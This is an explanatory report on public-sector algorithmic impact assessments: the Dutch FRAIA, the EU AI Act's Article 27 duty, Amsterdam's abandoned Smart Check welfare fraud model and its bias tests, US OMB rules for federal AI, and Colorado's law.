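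| Part of the 2021 form | Questions | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Not graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why: purpose and legal basis | 8 | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. What: data and algorithm | 23 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. How: use and effects | 19 | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 7 | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

About three in ten of the 570 answers were incomplete. Four of the ten assessments were strong, but the other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The ministry had invited dozens of organisations, and those that agreed to share their work may well have been the more confident ones, so the typical FRAIA could be worse, though ten assessments are too few to tell.

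In weak answers about data quality, teams often named the person who checks the data but not what the check had found. Weak answers also tended to describe effects on the team's own organisation and overlook those on citizens. In three assessments it was unclear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which made it hard to judge whether the algorithm was needed. Within part 4, teams most often fell short on necessity, because they had not looked into alternatives or mitigations. The necessity step is the most likely to change a design, because it requires teams to think of a different one.

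Blijden and colleagues caution against judging the FRAIA only by its paperwork. All five organisations said it had started an ethical discussion that had barely taken place before, and the completed forms left out some of what participants said. Staff said that assessing an algorithm already in use felt like catching up on overdue maintenance, and that the FRAIA had more effect during development. The interviewers' list of questions included whether an assessment had ever led an organisation to conclude that it could not use an algorithm, but the published report does not give the answers.

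The ministry released the new version of the FRAIA in February 2026, just before this evaluation came out. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) describes it as simpler, with a separate guidance document. The total number of questions has still risen from 57 to 68. Part 2, which users had found repetitive, has gone from 23 questions to 18. Part 4 has gone from 7 to 16, but a team can skip nine of these if existing law settles the matter. The final weighing now has its own closing part, with space for action points.

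The new instructions recommend sessions of four to seven people, including a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer, and advise against holding them just before a delivery deadline. They allow for legal research between sessions, which should help with part 4. But teams still decide for themselves when an answer is good enough.

### The EU duty

The update also marks the questions that correspond to Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which will require many public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The duty now starts on 2 December 2027, after the Act's high-risk rules were postponed.

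*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk would affect fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, except when they use AI to run critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. Hiring is a high-risk use, so a city council that uses AI to rank job applicants must do an assessment, but a private company that does the same is exempt unless it provides public services.

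The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one made by the provider. It must update the information if circumstances change. It must also notify the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) and submit the completed template. The law firm Taylor Wessing calls the exemptions from notification very limited.

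The deployer does not need the authority's approval, so the effect of notification depends on whether anyone reads the templates and follows up on them. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, wants governments to give these authorities enough money, staff and technical support.

A FRIA covers less than the FRAIA. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, whom the system may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It does not have to address whether the system works, whether it needs the system, or whether the benefits justify the harm. A council could therefore complete a FRIA without considering the plain diploma filter. Other laws may require the council to justify the tool, but the FRAIA requires the team to do so in the same session as the engineer.

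The European Parliament's 2023 draft went further than the final text, requiring detailed mitigation plans and an account of harms to marginalised people, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*. Consulting the people affected is now only a recommendation. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the article's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. One advantage of the narrower list is that a small municipality can complete it without hiring a human rights lawyer, since most of the organisations in the Dutch evaluation had no such lawyer.

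### The overlap with data protection

Many deployers will also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and Article 27 lets them reuse it wherever it already covers the required information. The DPIA focuses on harm from processing personal data. As ICTRecht's *AI in the public sector* points out, a system can comply fully with data protection law and still infringe fundamental rights. A DPIA for the ranking tool would thoroughly cover how long the council keeps CVs and who can see them, but it might include little about a recruiter who never reads past the first page of the list.

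Most organisations in the Dutch pilots found it redundant to do both a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and Straatman and colleagues recommend merging them. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, shows one way to merge them. A data protection officer describes the project and the AI system once, establishes which assessments the law requires, and completes them in the same 64-page document.

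Merging the privacy assessment with the FRAIA risks letting privacy, the more familiar subject, crowd out other rights. Blijden and colleagues also received six privacy assessments, all reasonable to excellent, and found that a thorough one could accompany a hastily completed FRAIA. Public bodies have had years of guidance from data protection authorities but little comparable guidance on other rights. A merged form saves the team from describing the system twice, but it still needs separate answers on equal treatment and the other rights at stake.

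### The draft template, with an example

The European Commission published a draft template for the FRIA on 16 November 2026. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the template follows the structure of Article 27 and uses questions to guide deployers through it. A draft notice covers matters such as who must carry out a FRIA and how it relates to the provider's duties. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will help them fill it in.

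The table works through the six required elements for an invented city council that buys the ranking tool from a vendor.

| Required element | The council's entry | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The tool ranks applicants for office jobs. A recruiter reads the top 50 CVs and invites eight people to interview | Council |
| Period and frequency | Two years from January 2028, for about 40 vacancies a year | Council |
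| People affected | All applicants, especially parents and carers with career gaps and people who have been ill | Council, ideally after talking to applicants |
| Specific risks of harm | Qualified people with career gaps rank too low for anyone to read their CVs | Mostly the vendor, which knows the training data and test results |
| Human oversight | For each vacancy, the recruiter also reads 20 CVs drawn at random from below the top 50 | Council, following the vendor's instructions |
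| Measures if the harm occurs | A named manager suspends the tool, and a person rereads the CV of anyone who complains | Council |

The random sample is an engineering decision because it changes human review. It also lets the council look for a fault in a model it cannot inspect. Suppose a vacancy attracts 300 applicants, and 25 of the 250 ranked below the top 50 are well qualified. A random sample of 20 from those 250 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of the 25. One overlooked candidate doesn't prove that the tool penalises career gaps, but 40 vacancies a year would give the council 800 sampled CVs, enough to begin checking whether qualified people with gaps are ranked below the top 50 unusually often.

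The council could also complete the field with a weaker answer, such as "recruiters remain responsible for the final decision", which is true but would change nothing. Whether the authority would object to such an answer may matter more than the template's wording.

### Grading harm to rights

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks of harm but gives no scale for grading them. The FRAIA's grades combine the importance of the affected aspect of a right with the extent of the infringement. Teams consider the likelihood of harm separately, so a grave but improbable harm doesn't look minor at the outset. However, they have to decide how important one aspect of a right is compared with another, and two teams may well disagree.

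*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded research projects. The method is expert advice without official status, though Mantelero designed it to match the AI Act. Researchers assess each right separately, grading the likelihood and the severity of harm on four levels. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights.

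The ban on averaging prevents mild harms to some rights from masking a severe harm to another. If the ranking tool did the most severe harm to equal treatment and the least severe to four other rights, scores of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 would average 1.6, and the tool would look fairly harmless. Canada's questionnaire has a similar weakness, because a project can have a grave effect in one area and still receive a modest total. With separate grades, the official who decides sees the worst one. However, separate grades do not produce a single ranking of projects, which an office with hundreds of systems might want when deciding which to examine first.

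In October 2026, the Catalan data protection authority released a free desktop program for this kind of grading. It rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The program is too new for there to be evidence on whether its users change their systems.

### Whether the duty can reach the developer

In the council's example, the fault lies in the vendor's model, and Article 27 does not require the vendor to fix it. The council has the most leverage over the vendor before it signs the contract. If it drafts the FRIA while comparing products, it can demand test results for people with career gaps and choose a vendor that provides them. But the law only requires the assessment before first use, and by then the council may have already paid for the tool and trained its recruiters, which would make the tool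 much harder to abandon.

Developers can also take part in the assessment. Several did in the Dutch pilots, where they answered technical questions and generally called the sessions instructive. The public bodies said they understood their algorithms better as a result. But some developers complained about the time, which they said they would have to bill to the client. One saw a possible "catch-22" because many questions have no answer early in a project, and by the time there may be answers, the design is harder to change.

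Because deployers are allowed to reuse a provider's assessment, a vendor with 200 public customers might write one for all of them. Admitting a fault in it would put off every buyer, so the vendor would have a strong reason to fix the fault. But the vendor could also write a reassuring document that 200 councils attach without reading. The vendor cannot know how far down the list of candidates a particular council's recruiters read, so each council still needs to answer that part itself.

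General-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that a council adapts for several tasks, is harder to assess. Gerards and colleagues note that public bodies almost always build such systems on an outside supplier's pre-trained model, and usually cannot find out about its training data or biases. The system's purpose may also be too vague to weigh against a right. In such cases the deployer can limit what staff use the system for and check its output, but it has little influence over the model. A public body that develops its own system, as Amsterdam did with the welfare fraud model discussed in the next section, does not face this obstacle.

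The EU duty has not started, so there are no FRIAs under it to evaluate. The Commission's AI Office has invited deployers to test the draft template on one of their own systems, with expressions of interest due by 4 December 2026. If the Office asks deployers to record the system's design before they begin, then log each change and the reason for it, the test could provide the evidence on design that the Dutch pilots did not collect.

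## Amsterdam's abandoned welfare fraud model

Smart Check was a machine-learning model that the city of Amsterdam built in-house to select welfare applications for investigation. The city put it through the Dutch FRAIA and several other assessments, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and stopped that November because it could not rule out discrimination.

In 2025 the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation, which also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, but privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. So the reporters wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, and the officials returned only totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years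 trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the new figures were in the same direction.

### The aim and the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and sends it to investigators if it looks suspicious. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) stresses that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt by catching errors early, because people who receive too much have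 to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Officials knew how badly such projects could go. A national algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents who received childcare benefits, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In February 2020, a court in The Hague had ruled against the law behind SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. As *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts, the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy.

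The team chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic of an application, so staff can see what raised the score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The team left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background.

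The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, caseworkers had decided which of these cases deserved investigation, and the city admitted that their labels were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been harsher on migrants, the model could learn to be harsher too. Second, the training cases were unlike ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the people they normally dealt with.

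### Approval from the reviewers, rejection from the welfare council

Smart Check's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, the FRAIA, a separate AI impact assessment, an information security scan and an ethical guide. The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

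The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates that advised the city on welfare policy, opposed the plan. City staff presented it to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with the council twice more. In March 2022 the council called on the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was "disproportionate". According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected to the lack of democratic control and to variables such as year of birth, which it considered discriminatory.

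The developers removed age and some other variables in response, and continued the project. This is good evidence that an objection changed the design, because the council named a variable, the team removed it, and both the city and the journalists credit the council. No comparable change is credited to the formal assessments. According to the city's register entry, the assessments showed which risks remained and staff took several measures, but the entry does not link any measure to a particular assessment. Some of the human safeguards may have come from the assessments. An employee had to confirm that each flagged application deserved investigation, a second employee investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too much.

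### Four ways to measure fairness

To test for bias, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were mistaken. But a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
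|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged applicants, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

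Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the false discovery rate. When the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was more often wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it reasoned that all groups should bear the burden of needless investigations equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also more practical because the city can calculate it without knowing how many unflagged applications contained errors.

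However, this choice made the gap look smaller. On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones. Among people who had done nothing to warrant investigation, the difference was about 70%. The two measures are connected by a simple formula:

false positive share = false positive rate × share of the group that needs no investigation

The figures in the table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 26% for Dutch applicants. As long as the groups differ in how many people need no investigation, a model that wrongly flags people cannot be equal on both measures. All these figures except statistical parity also depend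 on the investigators' verdicts being correct. If investigators were too quick to find fault with migrants, the model wrongly flagged more migrants than the table shows.

### Correcting the data

The test in May 2022 also showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The team ran the same test on the caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

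The team knew that the city would cancel the project if it could not correct the bias, so it reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the data contained 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled that way. The team could count each of the 60 labelled non-Western applicants as about 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25 cases, so that each set adds up to 50. It would do the reverse for Western applicants. Half of each group is then investigation-worthy in the weighted data, which makes the model less likely to penalise characteristics that are more common among non-Western applicants.

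The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. Based on these results, the city went ahead with a live pilot.

But the correction widened the gap in the false discovery rate, as well as the gap between other applicants and full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often. Lighthouse Reports later found the bias against parents, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city on its AI systems, warned officials that reweighting by nationality could reduce bias against migrants as a whole while leaving the model biased against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Such bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

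### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. (The city dates its start to April, Lighthouse Reports to June.) This time an investigation could have consequences for the applicant. The model was again biased, but in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Under the five levels of effect, the reweighting counts as a change to the design, but the improvement did not last.

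Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. Both conclusions are less certain without that comparison.

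Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the threshold. More than half the cases in the training data were worth investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications. The city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

Some of the gap between women and men may have been due to chance. Suppose 800 of the applicants were women and 800 were men, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the women. A 22% gap would then mean it wrongly flagged about 66 of the men. If the model treated men and women identically, a difference at least that large would still occur about one time in five. This may be why the city calls its own bias analysis inconclusive while the journalists report that bias re-emerged. A larger pilot would have given a clearer answer, but it would also have exposed more people to a model that might be discriminating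 against them.

### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" establish that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that the project carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm proved heavily biased, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Council members endorsed his decision in April 2024.

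Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes mounting political pressure before the decision. The pilot's results are hard to separate from that pressure, because they gave opponents their best argument and the earlier scandals had made any sign of bias dangerous for the alderman.

| Engineering decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Use an explainable model and leave out gender and nationality | The city's own aims of transparency and fairness |
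| Remove age and some other variables | Objections from the Participation Council |
| Reweight the training data | The statistical bias test of May 2022 |
| Start the live pilot | Better test results after reweighting |
| Stop the project | The live pilot, together with political objections |

No formal assessment appears in the right-hand column, but the assessments may still have contributed. For example, the FRAIA includes questions about bias, which gave the team another reason to test for it. The published accounts don't show whether the team would have tested for bias without the FRAIA, though a city trying to avoid another scandal probably would have.

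The city also had no agreed standard for how sure it needed to be before ruling out bias. In October 2023, after the pilot, its executive replied to an audit of the city's rules for algorithms in general. It promised clearer rules on which bias analysis staff must carry out and when, and agreed to approve high-risk algorithms itself (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The auditors had also urged it to discuss with the city council how much certainty to demand. The law offers limited help. According to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), lawyers and data scientists are still often unsure how far statistical measures match the legal test for discrimination.

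### Did the process work?

On a favourable reading, testing changed what Amsterdam did. The city tested its model before using it, corrected a bias it found, tried the new version on a limited number of people, and abandoned it when the results were poor. It spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. De Koning valued Amsterdam's willingness to find out whether the model worked instead of insisting that it did.

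The critics reply that the city should never have reached the pilot. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had opposed the system partly because of the risk that it would discriminate. De Zwart acknowledged the city had used every tool advocates of responsible AI recommend, but said it had still pursued "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, pointed out that councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. She thought questions such as when profiling is justified were political and could not be reduced to a checkbox.

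The city and the Participation Council disagree mainly about what to compare the model with. The city compared it with its caseworkers, arguing in the register that a more accurate model would be proportionate because it would subject fewer people to needless investigations. The council asked whether catching a small number of irregular applications could justify this use of everyone's data at all. The pilot seriously weakened the city's argument, which depended on the model being more accurate and less biased, but it could not settle the council's objection, which would also apply to an accurate model.

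The record supports the favourable reading on testing. Bias tests and a limited pilot exposed faults that remained despite the reviewers' approval, and the city acted on them. But the record supports the critics on the question of purpose. Under the FRAIA, a team should stop if an algorithm's harm to rights is out of proportion to its benefits. The council argued this point to the city in March 2022, but the city changed the variables and carried on. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the model despite the objection.

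It is also unclear whether welfare applicants are better off. The city went back to using caseworkers, whom its analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy that the city had in effect chosen that bias without debating it. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and said her group had always maintained this. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

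## US rules on impact assessments: federal agencies and the states

Amsterdam's decision to end Smart Check was political, but US federal agencies are required to stop any risky use of AI that doesn't meet a set of minimum practices, including an impact assessment. This rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

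OMB first issued the rule in March 2024, under President Biden, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which set a new deadline of 3 April 2026.

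*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) finds more continuity than change between the two memoranda. The new version keeps the definition of AI, most of the practices and the stop rule. It drops the duties to notify people harmed by an AI-enabled decision and to let people opt out of such decisions. It also drops a separate instruction to monitor for discrimination, though agencies must still look for violations of civil rights law. Friedler contributed to the first memorandum and may be inclined to stress how much of it remains, but the comparison relies on quoted passages from both texts.

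M-25-21 states that it creates no rights or obligations for the public. Anyone challenging a missing AI assessment would therefore need to rely on another law, unlike opponents of a project that lacks an environmental impact statement.

### What counts as high-impact

M-25-21 merges M-24-10's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into a single "high-impact" category. AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors and screening candidates for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption for a specific use by explaining its reasons in writing to its chief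 AI officer, a post every agency must fill, and publishing a summary.

Many borderline cases depend on the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool can strongly influence who gets the job by summarising and recommending candidates without having to meet any of the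 minimum practices.

OPM's reasoning doesn't cover everyone affected by the applicant-ranking tool. Suppose 300 people apply for a federal job and the recruiter reads only the 50 CVs the tool ranks highest. The recruiter may review those 50 independently, but nobody reviews the other 250, so the ranking is the only basis for rejecting them. By OPM's own test this use should be high-impact, but an agency that considers only the candidates it interviews could easily conclude otherwise.

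FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that Friedler would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to determine. That test would cover the ranking tool, but it would also require full assessments of minor aids, such as a search function that helps an official find a file.

### The minimum practices and the assessment

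An agency must meet seven minimum practices for each high-impact use:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an AI impact assessment;
- monitor performance and harmful effects;
- train the people who operate the system;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; and
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

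The impact assessment has seven required parts. The right-hand column applies them to a federal agency that buys the ranking tool.

| Required content | What the agency would record |
|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process | Whether the tool finds better candidates than recruiters do without it |
| Quality and suitability of the data and model | Which past hires the model learned from, and what the data reveal about legally protected groups |
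| Potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned mitigations | The effect on applicants with career gaps, and what the agency will do about it |
| Reassessment | The date of the next check, and how to retest after a major update |
| Costs | The licence fee, set against recruiters' hours saved |
| Independent review | Comments from an employee who had no part in developing the tool |
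| Risk acceptance | The signature of the official who accepts the remaining risk |

Unlike the EU's Article 27, the first part covers whether the system is better than what it replaces. The agency must also consider the effects of not using AI, which would include the kind of bias that Amsterdam found among its caseworkers.

If a vendor keeps its model secret, M-25-21 requires the agency to test it in another way, for example by querying it and observing the outputs. The agency could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career gap and compare their ranks. This would reveal the fault before it affected any real applicant, and the agency could then demand a correction or buy a different tool.

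The reviewer works for the agency that wants the system, which limits the review's independence. The memorandum also sets no level of harm at which an official must refuse to sign. It tells agencies to stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", but lets each agency decide what counts as proper.

### The stop rule and its exceptions

If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. Canada's directive and the Dutch FRAIA have no equally direct penalty for skipping an assessment. But the US rule is much clearer about a missing assessment than about an unfavourable one. An agency has completed its assessment if it finds a serious risk, plans some mitigation and has an official accept the remaining risk.

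A chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary of it.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people must be able to opt in and out, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for early trials, since an agency can't measure real-world performance without a trial. But Amsterdam's pilot shows that a trial can have real consequences for the people in it.

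### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, excluding those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12% were high-impact, down from roughly 16% in the equivalent categories for 2024. Part of the drop is due to NASA, whose reported uses rose from 18 to 425 after it began listing research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

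No government-wide figures show how many of these uses agencies had assessed, changed or ended by the deadline. The available counts are partial:

| Outcome | What is known |
|---|---|
| Classed as high-impact | 445 uses |
| Presumed high-impact, then ruled out | 110 uses |
| Assessed | No total. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Waived | No total. The Energy Department reported one waiver |
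| Redesigned | No total |
| Ended or moved back | No total. Veterans Affairs retired or moved back four high-impact uses, and Homeland Security retired three |

The figure of 445 comes from an unofficial register, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, and is consistent with the 12% share. The register lists an appeal process for only 16 uses and shows that, for each safeguard, roughly seven in ten agencies gave no information. A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and many of the uses had not been deployed, so the practices did not yet apply to them.

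FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done shortly after the 3 April deadline. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, yet its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not meet all the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

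Some agencies reclassified their tools instead. The Energy Department decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory were not high-impact after all, which exempted them from the practices. That may well be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. More oddly, the department's waiver excused a document search tool from independent review even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

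Reclassification began before M-25-21. In 2024 Homeland Security first put 33% of its AI uses in the rights or safety categories, but the share fell to about 20% after it downgraded several immigration tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

The department's record since then is the hardest to reconcile with the stop rule. In January 2026 its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, was using the face-matching app Mobile Fortify in the field without having finished the impact assessment, FedScoop reported. The department updated its inventory only in July, with most of the safeguard fields filled in for its more than 50 high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But ICE had relabelled a licence plate tracking tool, operational since September 2025, as a pilot and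 deleted its safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". The border agency downgraded a traveller identity tool without explanation and erased entries it had already completed.

ICE also retired two high-impact tools between January and July. Hurricane Score had been used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a person awaiting an immigration decision was to abscond. The other tool screened job applicants' CVs and had been in use only since January. The timing fits the stop rule, but FedScoop reports no official reason for either retirement, and a Brookings Institution researcher guessed that Hurricane Score had not been useful.

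Agencies also retire AI tools for ordinary reasons. About 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory, which agencies compiled before the deadline, had already been retired. Veterans Affairs withdrew or moved back four uses, about 4% of its deployed high-impact uses. The comparison is rough because the two percentages cover different kinds of system and different periods, but 4% is no more than normal turnover might produce.

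### What the auditors found

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have checked some of these claims. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the inspector general for tax administration examined five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found testing documents for only one. Staff said they had checked the data in every case but had not prioritized documenting the checks. That may be true, but a reviewer cannot verify it without records. The IRS committed to completing impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. The stop rule required it to switch off any unassessed use in April unless a waiver or exemption applied.

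The inventories are incomplete too. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the IRS had left out several AI tools it had under contract to help build criminal cases.

The inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency had reported no such uses, but it was running a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and the pilot was missing from its inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, while managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general has the stronger case, because the categories that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact include both loans and the detection of fraud against government services. The agency accepted all six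 of the inspector general's recommendations.

### Colorado and California

OMB's rules cover only the federal government's own AI. For private companies, the main duties come from states and cities, including New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring tools.

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in May 2024, would have required many deployers to make impact assessments for AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential decisions", such as those on hiring, lending, housing and health care. A deployer had to assess each system every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, data, performance and monitoring, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt.

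Supporters argued that rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved, so they cannot use ordinary discrimination law to challenge it. They therefore wanted the company to look for discrimination before it does harm. Business critics called the duties vague and costly, and warned that different rules in each state would discourage firms from using AI. They also objected that a deployer often lacks the information to assess a product it has bought.

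Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but urged legislators to revise it. In 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessment but keeps notice to individuals, and it requires an explanation of unfavourable decisions and a chance of human review. OMB, by contrast, kept the assessment and dropped notice to individuals. Because Colorado's original duty never took effect, it produced no assessments to study.

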